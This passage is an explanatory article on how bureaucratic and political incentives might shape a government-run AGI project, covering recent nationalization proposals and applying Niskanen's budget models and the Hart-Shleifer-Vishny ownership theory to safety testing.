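# Bureaucratic and Political Incentives in a State-Run AGI Effort

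## Proposals for a state-run AGI effort

A state-run AGI effort is a project, owned or directed by a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The people doing the work may be officials or contractors. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier AI. Since 2024, several American writers and one commission that advises the US Congress have proposed or predicted a government takeover of some or all of this work.

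Much of the argument is about incentives. Private labs answer to investors and compete for customers, so they may cut corners on safety to ship a model first. A government has no shareholders and could, in principle, wait. But officials also have people to please. Public choice theory is the study of politics and administration on the assumption that officials, like other people, pursue their own interests, such as a bigger budget, a promotion or re-election. The theory does not require corruption, since even an agency head who sincerely believes in the mission will want more money for it and dislike telling a congressional committee that the project is late.

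Economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and knows more about it. In a company, shareholders delegate to a board, the board to executives, and executives to research teams. In a state-run project, voters would delegate to Congress and the president, who would delegate to an agency head, and probably on to a contractor and its engineers. Information gets lost at each step. The engineers who test a model for dangerous behavior know how thorough the tests were, while the senator who votes on the project's funding sees a budget line and a briefing. Public agencies also tend to have several principals at once, who may want different things.

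### Forms of state control

A government could take control in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who employs the researchers and where the state's authority comes from.

| Form | Who employs the researchers | How the state controls the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agency laboratory | The government | Direct orders to civil servants or military staff |
| Government-owned, contractor-run laboratory | A company, university or nonprofit | Ownership of the site and equipment, plus the contract |
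| Forced merger of companies | A single company or joint venture | Compulsory contracts, control of chips, or political pressure |
| Equity stake with control | The existing companies | Votes, board seats or a veto |

Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is the best-known American example of a government-owned site run by a contractor. The contractor can hire people without following civil-service pay scales, which would be important for a state-run AGI effort because AI companies pay researchers very large sums.

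Even a forced merger, seemingly the most drastic option, might not require literal nationalization. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to compel companies to accept national defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. A president who sent the country's advanced chips to one project would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the act extends, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

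Equity is the mildest form of state involvement on paper, but it is also the easiest to misread, because shares give a government control only if they carry enough votes. A treasury that holds shares for the dividends has the same interest as other shareholders, and it gains a fiscal reason to want the companies to sell more. That would add the profit motive to the state's incentives instead of replacing it.

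### Who proposes what

The idea reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved in November 2024. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Both measures are meant to speed up development, and neither includes a safety condition. The plan looks more like defense procurement than an agency laboratory, since the money would go to companies. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task",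 which many writers would call superintelligence.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge more or less "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies, rather than be taken over by soldiers. They would deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

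Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also defends it. He argues that private labs cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a military weapon. His argument about safety bears most directly on incentives. Competing labs may all race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a lead over its rivals could use part of that lead for safety work. This is plausible, but it depends on the project's leaders believing that they are ahead, and a government that has justified the effort as a race with China may find that hard to admit. Aschenbrenner concedes that governments have "poor incentives" and says he is not confident that a government project would handle the hard decisions well. His own historical example is discouraging, since officials in the early days of atomic research gave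 the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and did so after months of waiting.

Pooling resources would also speed up development, which has both benefits and risks for safety. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that consolidating computing power under one organization would, on its own, bring forward the growth of AI training by about a year. With a full national effort, a training run that Epoch had earlier considered for the end of the decade could happen by the end of 2027. The effort's annual cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during the Apollo moon program.

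Some critics of the commission prefer the Apollo program as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a national program of that size but object to a secret, military one, which they think would concentrate power, lose public trust and feed an arms race. They want an open, civilian program that pays for safety research, energy, data and technical approaches that companies neglect. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, goes further and argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. The choice between the two models also affects incentives. Few outsiders could check the safety claims of a classified project, while a public one would encourage legislators to seek a share of the spending.

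Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralized project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether centralization is a good idea. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the status quo does. Drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she proposes measures including a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over the training of new models, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and protected channels for dissent. Most of these measures are needed only because the project's leaders might not seek out bad news and act on it.

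Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders made a quite different case for public ownership in August 2026, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies began with promises to put humanity first and then gave way to market pressure. If the companies fail financially, which neither has done, Schneier and Sanders would move their research to public agencies akin to the national laboratories, under congressional oversight, and turn their data centers into something like local water or power utilities. Staff would earn civil-service salaries, and anyone who objected could leave. The plan covers state-run frontier AI but not the pursuit of AGI, since Schneier and Sanders call the goal of supplanting humans "fanciful" and "anti-social" and want the labs to drop it. They say more about what democratic oversight should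 achieve than about why Congress would provide it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and would take it out of the hands of oligarchs now, whether or not the companies fail.

Equity stakes have attracted support from both left and right. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for the public to own half of the large AI companies. By September he and Representative Greg Casar had also proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

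Policy analyst Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2026. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, but thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which many firms try many things. Under public ownership, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, replacing the test of the market with political judgement. If society needs protection or a share of the wealth, he would rather use general regulation and broad taxes.

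Thierer's argument is strongest on innovation, but people who fear that AI is moving too fast might see slower innovation as a benefit. His point about officials picking technical approaches is harder to dismiss, because nobody yet knows which methods will make very capable AI safe. A project that commits to one approach for political reasons could make a mistake that competing labs would have exposed.

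### What exists in December 2026

No government laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere, is known to lead frontier AI development. Schneier and Sanders list Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI labs, but companies still produce the strongest models. The US government has large AI programs, but they support researchers and apply AI to science, which falls short of building AGI. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, to which agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The National Science Foundation has launched a center to widen researchers' access to computing power, as Kelley (2026) described in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

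The government's relationship with the frontier companies remains mostly voluntary. Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualify. The order expressly creates no power to require a license. In late September the administration added an accord with the industry, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That same month Trump directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but some have yet to do so, according to *Trump's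 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

Trump first floated an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, a branch of the military (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*). In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members. The force is the closest thing to a new institution, but its membership makes it look more like a steering group of senior officials than a service branch, and it has no known laboratory. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to say it was wrong.

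Less is known about China. Its government subsidizes AI heavily as part of a drive for self-sufficiency, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and state-owned enterprises made up 54 percent of the market value of the 100 largest firms on Chinese exchanges in June 2024. Yet there is no public evidence of a central Chinese laboratory dedicated to AGI, though a secret project is possible there or in the United States. Schneier and Sanders describe China's AI developers as competitors that trail the leading American labs by a few months and give away comparable models.

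### The incentives and the evidence

Whether a state-run effort would be safer than a commercial one depends on how several pressures play out together:

- Agency heads may seek the largest budget they can get. Extra money could pay for careful testing, or simply for a bigger model.
- Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, through laws called appropriations, while safety research may need many years.
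- Presidents and legislators want visible results before elections, and a promised date can arrive before the tests are finished.
- Legislators steer spending toward their own districts (distributive politics), which can protect a program long after its purpose or its safety has come into doubt.
- Officials tend to choose whatever critics are least likely to hold against them. Such blame avoidance might make them slow to release a risky model, or afraid to look slow beside a foreign rival.
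- Agencies compete for control, and a civilian program may drift toward military uses. The gradual extension of a program beyond its original purpose is called mission creep.
- Contractors know more than the officials who supervise them and may come to dominate the agency that pays them, a situation known as capture.
- One part of the government would have to enforce safety rules against another part, possibly a more powerful and more secretive one.

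All the evidence on these points is indirect. Formal theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and often which assumption matters most, but not whether a real agency fits them. In experiments and surveys, researchers can change one thing at a time and see how officials respond, though the choices are usually hypothetical and officials face no consequences for a wrong answer. Statistical comparisons of public and private operators draw on real accidents and real money. However, governments do not choose at random what to own, so a difference in safety may come from the kind of plant or the age of the equipment. These comparisons are also most informative about frequent, modest accidents, while the accident that people fear from AGI would be rare and perhaps irreversible.

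Case histories can show how a deadline or a rivalry influenced the people making a safety decision, although they are a biased sample because historians and investigators write far more about disasters than about quietly postponed launches. Budget and audit records cover spending, delays and contractors well, but they don't show the risks a project avoided. Statutes and court records show who may inspect whom and what penalties apply, but not how an inspector would fare against a project that the president calls vital to national survival. Almost all of this material comes from rockets, reactors, weapons and public works, where engineers can usually say what a safe design looks like. Nobody can yet do that for AGI, so a supervisor would have more trouble telling careful work from careless work. The only evidence directly about frontier AI is the conduct of today's commercial labs, which shows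 the effects of the profit motive under competition but not how the same researchers would behave if a government employed them.

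## Theory: what agencies try to maximize

Budget maximization is the idea that agency heads seek the largest budget they can get. It comes mainly from William Niskanen, an American economist with long experience as a defense analyst. He outlined it in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). An official may care about salary, reputation, power, or the freedom to change things. Niskanen argued that all of these grow with the agency's budget, so his assumption covers idealists as well as careerists.

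If he was right, a state-run AGI effort would tend to train more or larger models than its government has good reason to want, even if the people in charge were honest and competent. That conclusion depends heavily on who has more bargaining power in budget talks.

### Niskanen's model

The model has two parties. The sponsor, usually a legislature or one of its committees, provides the money and knows how much it values each amount of output. The agency does the work, and only the agency knows what the work costs. The agency makes one offer, a set amount of output for a set budget, which the sponsor can accept or refuse but not renegotiate. Since refusing would leave the sponsor with nothing, it accepts any offer worth at least the price. The agency can therefore ask for the full value of the output, as long as the budget covers its costs.

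Suppose the agency's output is Q training runs per year. An additional run is worth 100 − Q to the sponsor (in millions of dollars), so each run is worth less than the one before, and Q runs are worth 100Q − Q²/2 in total. Each run costs 60. The efficient number is 40, because the next run would then be worth exactly what it costs. Those 40 runs are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, for a gain of 800.

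The agency head, however, wants the largest budget the sponsor will accept. That budget would peak at 5,000 for 100 runs, but 100 runs would cost 6,000. The agency therefore expands until its budget only just covers its costs, where 100Q − Q²/2 equals 60Q. This happens at 80 runs, with total value and total cost both at 4,800. The last 40 runs cost 2,400 and are worth only 1,600, so they cancel the gain from the first 40. An auditor would find no waste, since every dollar went into training.

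If a run costs 20, the agency could cover the cost of up to 160 runs. But the sponsor puts no value on any run after the hundredth, so the agency stops there. It receives 5,000 and spends 2,000 on training. The remaining 3,000 is slack, the part of a budget that exceeds the minimum cost of the work done. In this example, slack appears whenever a run costs less than 50. Below that cost, cheaper runs increase neither output nor the budget.

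The agency can also try to make the sponsor want more. Suppose officials persuade Congress to value every run at 20 more than before. At a unit cost of 60, the agency would then get 120 runs and a budget of 7,200, which is 50% more than before. Niskanen expected agency heads to spend much of their time on such promotion, with help from their suppliers, and to cite military "requirements" that the government must meet regardless of cost. For an AGI project, the suppliers would include chipmakers and cloud companies, and winning a race with China would be an obvious requirement to cite.

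### Slack as the goal

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, David Friedman uses two imaginary officials to illustrate the main objection to Niskanen's assumption. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, because a budget's appeal lies in the part its holder is free to spend.

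Migué and Bélanger (1974), in *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion*, had already built this idea into the theory with an official who maximizes slack, which they call the discretionary budget. In the example, an agency head who wants slack and can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would choose the efficient 40 runs at a unit cost of 60, charge the sponsor 3,200 and keep the remaining 800. The sponsor still overpays, but the agency no longer produces the extra runs.

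Niskanen came to accept this view, writing in *A Reassessment* (1996) that economists should drop budget maximization entirely and assume that officials maximize the discretionary budget. The original assumption had bothered him even in 1971, because waste seemed more common in practice than his model predicted. He also suspected that his years in defense had misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have a stronger wish to see it grow than civilians, who can move to another agency.

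Niskanen's original model still holds as a special case for officials whom the economist Anthony Downs called "zealots", who are so devoted to their agency's output that they cut waste to produce more of it. Niskanen thought zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who want to use the money differently. But an AGI laboratory might have unusually many zealots, since many people join the field because they believe in building AGI. Others join because they fear AGI, and they would be zealots for safety.

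### What the sponsor can do

The sponsor in Niskanen's model is strangely passive. It reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the agency choose, as Miller and Moe point out in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983). Niskanen argued in defense that legislators who want more of a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the committee then presents the whole legislature with a yes-or-no vote. Miller and Moe reply that appropriations committees have a reputation for frugality, and that if committees behave as Niskanen described, the legislature deserves much of the blame.

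They rebuilt the model with a committee that represents the whole legislature and pays a flat price per unit of output. In one version, the committee first reveals how many units it would buy at each price, and the agency uses this to quote the price that suits it best. In the other, the committee hides its demand and makes the agency say first how much it would supply at each price. An agency head who wants a large budget then has no better strategy than to report the true average cost, because offering all the output each price will cover also brings in the most money.

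Applying these rules to the training runs gives the following results:

| Motive and bargaining | Unit cost 60 | Unit cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 40 runs, budget 2,400 | 80 runs, budget 1,600 |
| Wants budget, take-it-or-leave-it offer | 80 runs, budget 4,800, no slack | 100 runs, budget 5,000, slack 3,000 |
| Wants slack, take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 runs, budget 3,200, slack 800 | 80 runs, budget 4,800, slack 3,200 |
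| Wants budget, committee reveals demand | 40 runs, budget 2,400, no slack | 50 runs, budget 2,500, slack 1,500 |
| Wants slack or profit, committee reveals demand | 20 runs, budget 1,600, slack 400 | 40 runs, budget 2,400, slack 1,600 |
| Wants budget, committee hides demand | 40 runs, budget 2,400, no slack | 80 runs, budget 1,600, no slack |

An agency head who wants a large budget will produce too much, too little or the right amount depending on how the committee bargains. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, likewise finds that Niskanen's result requires an agency that can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit. Without that power, the agency may produce less than a private industry would.

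A sponsor therefore has reason to understate what it wants. *The sponsor strikes back*, a mathematical study of the same relationship, concludes that a sponsor gets a better deal by doing so, either through deception or by publicly committing to a lower demand. A government in an AGI race would find this difficult, because once a president has told the country that its survival depends on building AGI first, the agency knows that Congress will pay almost anything.

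Sponsors can also audit an agency, replace its leaders and collect their own information. Niskanen accepted that committees do a good deal of this, but he doubted that they do it to save money. A legislator who exposes waste receives only a small part of the benefit, because the savings are spread over all taxpayers. Committee members may gain more by threatening closer scrutiny and accepting a share of the budget slack in return, for example as jobs and contracts in places they care about. On this account, an AGI project with a generous budget would spend a lot of money on things other than safety work and training runs.

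### Small units and autonomy

Other scholars doubt that senior officials care so much about money. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed the bureau-shaping model, in which officials try to arrange their agency so that their own work is pleasant and prestigious. They prefer a small, elite unit close to the center of power, with interesting work and few operational problems. When cuts come, they may protect the advisory core and hand the large, risky operations to another body. In a later review of the field, *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), Dunleavy also criticizes the early models for assuming a "woefully uninformed" legislature.

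James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, rejected the search for a single quantity that officials maximize. In *Bureaucracy* (1989) he wrote that agencies "are not billiard balls" and that officials who are free to choose respond to their workload, their colleagues' expectations and their own convictions. His former student John DiIulio quotes the passage in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). DiIulio once asked Wilson why he accepted rational choice theory for criminals but not for bureaucrats. Wilson thought the theory explained why career criminals break laws but not why most career public servants try to carry them out faithfully.

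Wilson did think that agencies generally tend to protect their autonomy, sometimes at the expense of growth. A Goodreads review of the book recounts his example of J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI, who declined to take on drug enforcement and organized crime because he feared the work would corrupt or distract his agents. A pure budget maximizer would have accepted both tasks and the money that came with them. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, agrees that autonomy explains agency behavior better than the looser idea of bureaucratic power. But this explanation is hard to test. Caughey and colleagues (2019) observe that formal theorists equate autonomy with discretion over policy, while historians stress an agency's reputation, its networks and its influence on what politicians want.

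### Tests of budget maximization

Niskanen's model predicts that total spending on a public service will fall when the service gets more expensive. In the example, if the cost of a training run rises from 60 to 70, the agency can afford only 60 runs instead of 80, and its budget falls from 4,800 to 4,200. Economists can test this by checking whether the price elasticity of demand is greater than one.

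McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, ran the first direct tests and found that existing research did not support the model's predictions about demand for either services or public employees. According to Conybeare, McGuire's survey covered three studies with 19 elasticities, only six of which were greater than one. But most of the studies concerned local government, where McGuire suggested that sponsors have more information and power than sponsors of federal agencies. Niskanen considered the price evidence mixed but broadly favorable to the model. He conceded that it was inconclusive, because nobody knows how voters themselves would respond to the same prices.

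In his own test, he looked at mergers and found that some combined agencies received larger budgets than they would have separately. He took this as a sign that size brings bargaining power. If he is right, merging the AI labs into one project could give it more bargaining power too, although a merged agency might get more money for other reasons, such as a new priority that caused the merger.

Niskanen thought the best evidence for his side came from school budgets. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied districts in Oregon and New York, looking at the budget each would fall back on if a proposed one failed. Where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than where it was adequate. Whoever proposes a budget can evidently ask for more when the consequences of rejecting it are severe.

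André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected the research on Niskanen's model in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (1991). Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), the volume's survey of quantitative tests, cites Thomas Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth of government. Self-interested officials could explain some of the rest, but so could legislators and lobbies. Niskanen admitted that none of the available tests could separate the bureaucratic explanation from the political one. He also cited research showing that officials' salaries depend only weakly on the size and growth of their agency's budget, which removes one of the original reasons to expect officials to maximize it.

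The evidence favors the claim that agencies and their committees often spend more than voters would choose. It gives much less support to the claim that agencies overproduce because their heads want the largest possible budget. None of these tests involved a research laboratory, and results from school districts are a poor guide to how a secret national project would behave.

### Consequences for safety

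To see how each motive might affect safety, suppose that thorough testing adds 10 to the cost of every training run, and that the sponsor won't pay extra for it because it cannot tell whether the testing was done. For a budget maximizer with a unit cost of 60, testing means 20 fewer runs and a budget 600 smaller, a strong reason to skip it. At a unit cost of 20, the same official would still get 100 runs and a budget of 5,000, and slack would cover the whole cost of testing. An official who wants slack itself would resent the expense at either unit cost.

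A wasteful agency may therefore be safer than a lean one that puts everything into output, because it can use its slack for safety staff, repeated tests and a few months' delay. It could just as easily use the slack for a grander building, though, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to choose safety unless its leaders care about safety or their professional colleagues would think less of them for neglecting it.

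Growth is more clearly dangerous. In the example with a unit cost of 60, the budget maximizer produces twice as many runs as a competitive industry would and four times as many as a private monopoly. If every run carries a small risk of disaster, the total risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Even the efficient number of 40 is too high if part of the harm would fall on people whose losses the sponsor ignores. The model therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a state-run AGI effort would slow down simply because it has no shareholders. But the model's competitive industry consists of firms selling an ordinary service, so it leaves out the race to be first that drives much of the worry about today's labs.

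Bureau-shaping officials would feel less pressure to expand. They might be happy with a few hundred excellent researchers, a group small enough to discuss a worrying result quickly. They would also be inclined to pass dull or risky work to contractors, and routine safety testing is often both dull and risky.

Autonomy could help or harm a state-run AGI project. A laboratory that guards its independence might refuse a political deadline or an unwanted military task, as Hoover refused drug cases. It would probably also be reluctant to admit outside inspectors, and a classified project would have legal grounds to exclude many of them. Few outsiders could then correct the staff, so much would depend on the staff's own standards.

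### How well the assumptions fit an AGI laboratory

The take-it-or-leave-it offer fits best at the start of the project. With no previous budget to fall back on, Congress would be choosing between the proposal and nothing, especially if commercial development had stopped. In later years, the previous year's budget would become the usual starting point, and committees would have more room to bargain.

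The assumption that an agency can hide its costs from its sponsor is only partly plausible for an AGI project. Chips and electricity have prices, and as long as private labs exist, the sponsor can compare their spending with the project's. The cost of adequate safety testing is much harder to estimate, since nobody knows how much testing would be adequate. An agency could therefore hide neglect of safety testing more easily than it could overstate the cost of computing power.

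In Niskanen's 1971 model, the sponsor also knows what the output is worth to it. Congress would not know this, because legislators would learn what the next training run might achieve largely from the people asking for the money. This gives the agency an advantage that the model did not include. It is also not safe to assume that each run is worth less than the one before. In a race, the run that reaches AGI could seem more valuable than all the earlier ones together, so an agency that expects its next run to succeed has no natural stopping point.

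Niskanen's preferred remedy for oversized agencies was to have several of them compete, with the legislature moving work to whichever performed best. He also suggested paying senior officials more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget. He acknowledged that both ideas require a good measure of output. In an AGI project, legislators can count training runs and benchmark scores far more easily than they can measure care, so either reform could lead agencies to save money by cutting testing. Competing agencies would also recreate inside the government the race that a single project was supposed to end.

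## Theory: how ownership affects corner-cutting

Care in testing is hard to measure and hard to secure by contract. Economists call it non-contractible quality, meaning quality that matters but can't be specified and enforced in advance. A government can contractually require an AI lab to run ten named tests on every new model, but it can't usefully require the lab to search for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because no court could tell whether the lab had really tried.

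Ownership carries residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract or law leaves open. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny use this idea in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) to work out when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a company. They argue that ownership would make no difference if contracts could cover everything, because the government could get the same result from an employee as from a contractor.

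A dispute in February 2026 shows why these rights matter for AI. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, writes that the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to change its terms of service and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The department eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. It resorted to threats because Anthropic owned the technology and could refuse, whereas the department could have ordered a state laboratory to comply.

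### The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model

In the model, a government wants a service, such as a prison, and one manager runs it. A basic contract sets the price and some of the terms. The manager can also put effort into two things that the contract does not cover:

- Effort e goes into cost cuts, which save c(e) but lower quality by b(e).
- Effort i goes into improvements, which are worth β(i) after paying for themselves.

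Society's net gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i), minus the effort e + i. Both the manager and the government can see what each change would do, but neither could prove it in court. Every change needs the owner's consent. If the two have to bargain over a change, they split the gain equally.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving while the government suffers the loss of quality. But the owner earns nothing from improvements unless the government agrees to pay for them, and bargaining leaves the owner with only half of their value.

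A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The manager and the government bargain over the saving minus the harm, so the harm reduces what the manager can gain. But the government can also replace the manager and have someone else carry out part of the idea. The share of the gain that would be lost without the original manager is λ, which is 0 for someone easily replaced and 1 for someone irreplaceable. The manager receives half of that share.

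In each case the manager keeps working until a little more effort brings in only as much as it costs. With c′, b′ and β′ for the extra saving, harm and improvement from one more unit of effort, the conditions are:

| | Cost cuts | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner improves quality too little and cuts costs too much, because the owner's condition for cost-cutting omits b′. The public manager does too little of both.

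Ownership here means the right to run the facility, regardless of who holds legal title. Hart and colleagues note that if the government owns a prison but sells a company the right to operate it for some years, the company has residual control, meaning it makes the decisions the contract doesn't cover. A government-owned, contractor-run AI laboratory could therefore behave like a private one unless officials keep the important decisions. The theory also treats regulation as a kind of incomplete contract, so a private lab under safety rules would still decide everything the rules leave out.

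### A worked example

Suppose that c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, in arbitrary units. Suppose also that cost cuts do severe harm, with b = 3√e, so the harm to quality is three quarters of the amount saved. The private owner ignores this harm and chooses e = 4, which saves 8, does 6 worth of harm and takes 4 units of effort, for a net loss of 2. Improvements add a net 3, so the total is 1. The public manager makes only tiny cost cuts, for a net gain of about 0.1. Improvements add a net 1.75, so the total is about 1.9.

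If the harm is mild, with b = √e, the private owner makes the same choices, but the cost cuts now bring a net gain of 2 and the total rises to 5. Under the public manager, the total is only about 2.7.

| Harm and owner | e | i | Net gain from cost cuts | Net gain from improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, best for society | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Severe, private | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
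| Severe, public | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| Mild, best for society | 2.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Mild, private | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Mild, public | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 2.73 |

The ranking reverses because the private owner's strong incentives are worth having only when cost cuts do little damage. Public ownership gives up most of the savings and many of the improvements to avoid the harm. With these numbers, public ownership is better once the harm exceeds about 63 percent of the saving.

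Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality can be higher or lower. In the mild case, the private owner's improvements add 4 to quality and the cost cuts subtract 2, so quality is slightly higher than under the public manager. In the severe case, the cuts subtract 6 and quality falls well below its starting level.

### Frontier AI in the model

An AI lab's most obvious way to cut costs is to shorten safety testing, which saves money and, in a race, weeks of time. The harm b is the extra risk that nobody has measured. Improvements include alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems do what people intend. How scarce the staff who can do this work are determines λ.

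Hart and colleagues favor private companies for garbage collection, where a cheaper crew does little damage, and for weapons, because the government can test a weapon against written requirements and needs inventive designers. They lean toward public ownership of prisons, especially maximum security ones, because a contract can't specify when a guard should use force. Frontier AI needs invention at least as much as weapons do, which favors private companies, but its most important safety properties are hard to specify in a contract, as a guard's conduct is, which favors public ownership.

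Prisons also show how much a detailed contract can miss. The American Correctional Association has 463 standards for adult institutions, and many of them require a written policy without specifying what it should contain. An AI contract could easily require a testing plan in the same way and let the lab decide what to test. ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention center in New Jersey partly by assuming lower wages. The contract allowed it to hire former warehouse guards, but it broke the terms on training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

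A Tennessee state report gave a more favorable account of a private prison but recorded 214 injuries there in fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state discounted the gap because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. Three prisons are also too few to show how ownership affects safety, and larger comparisons of ambulances, hospitals and nursing homes are better tests. The New Jersey case is more useful as a warning about supervision, because immigration officials didn't enforce even the terms that ESMOR was plainly violating. A government that hired a company to build AGI would need officials able and willing to enforce the contract.

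In the model, the case for public ownership is stronger when staff are hard to replace. If the manager in the example is irreplaceable (λ = 1), the public total rises from 1.9 to 3.2 when harm is severe and from 2.7 to 4.7 when it is mild. Frontier researchers may be nearly irreplaceable. In jhallard's account, a handful of people can make the difference between leading the field and falling behind, and a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

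But people who are hard to replace can also leave, whereas the manager in Hart and colleagues' model has no other customer to sell to. In an invented scenario in jhallard's essay, the government forces a lab to remove safety behavior from an AI model. Senior alignment researchers are probably the first to quit, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is an insider's guess about how colleagues would react, but it shows a real gap in Hart and colleagues' model, because a takeover could drive away the people whose bargaining power was supposed to make public ownership work.

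*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny simply assume that public managers are easier to replace. Its alternative explanation for weak public incentives is that government managers lack control rights and so face softer budget constraints, meaning they can expect more money if they overspend. An AGI project that a president considers vital would probably have a very soft budget, so its managers would gain little by skimping on tests to save money, though they might still skimp to save time.

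### Catastrophic harm

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. They admit this is a substantive assumption, because badly trained prison guards could do more damage than their training would have cost. The assumption is much harder to accept for AGI. Skipping a month of tests might save a few hundred million dollars but allow a disaster that costs vastly more.

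If the worked example instead has b = 6√e, the harm exceeds the saving by half. A government that can see the danger will pay a private owner not to make the cut, which gives the owner a reason to develop dangerous shortcuts in order to be paid for giving them up. If the government can't see the danger, the private owner makes the cut and society loses 5 in total. A public manager whose government also can't see the danger makes a much smaller cut, and society still gains 0.5 in total.

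So public ownership can be safer even when officials understand the risk no better than a company does, because nobody in the agency gains much from cutting corners. This protection depends on weak incentives, which a race could easily strengthen. Suppose the public manager gained as much from each week saved as a private owner would, perhaps because the president had promised AGI by a certain date. The manager would make the same dangerous cuts as the private owner while still putting little effort into improvements, and society would lose 6.25, more than under private ownership.

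### Customers, outsiders and politicians

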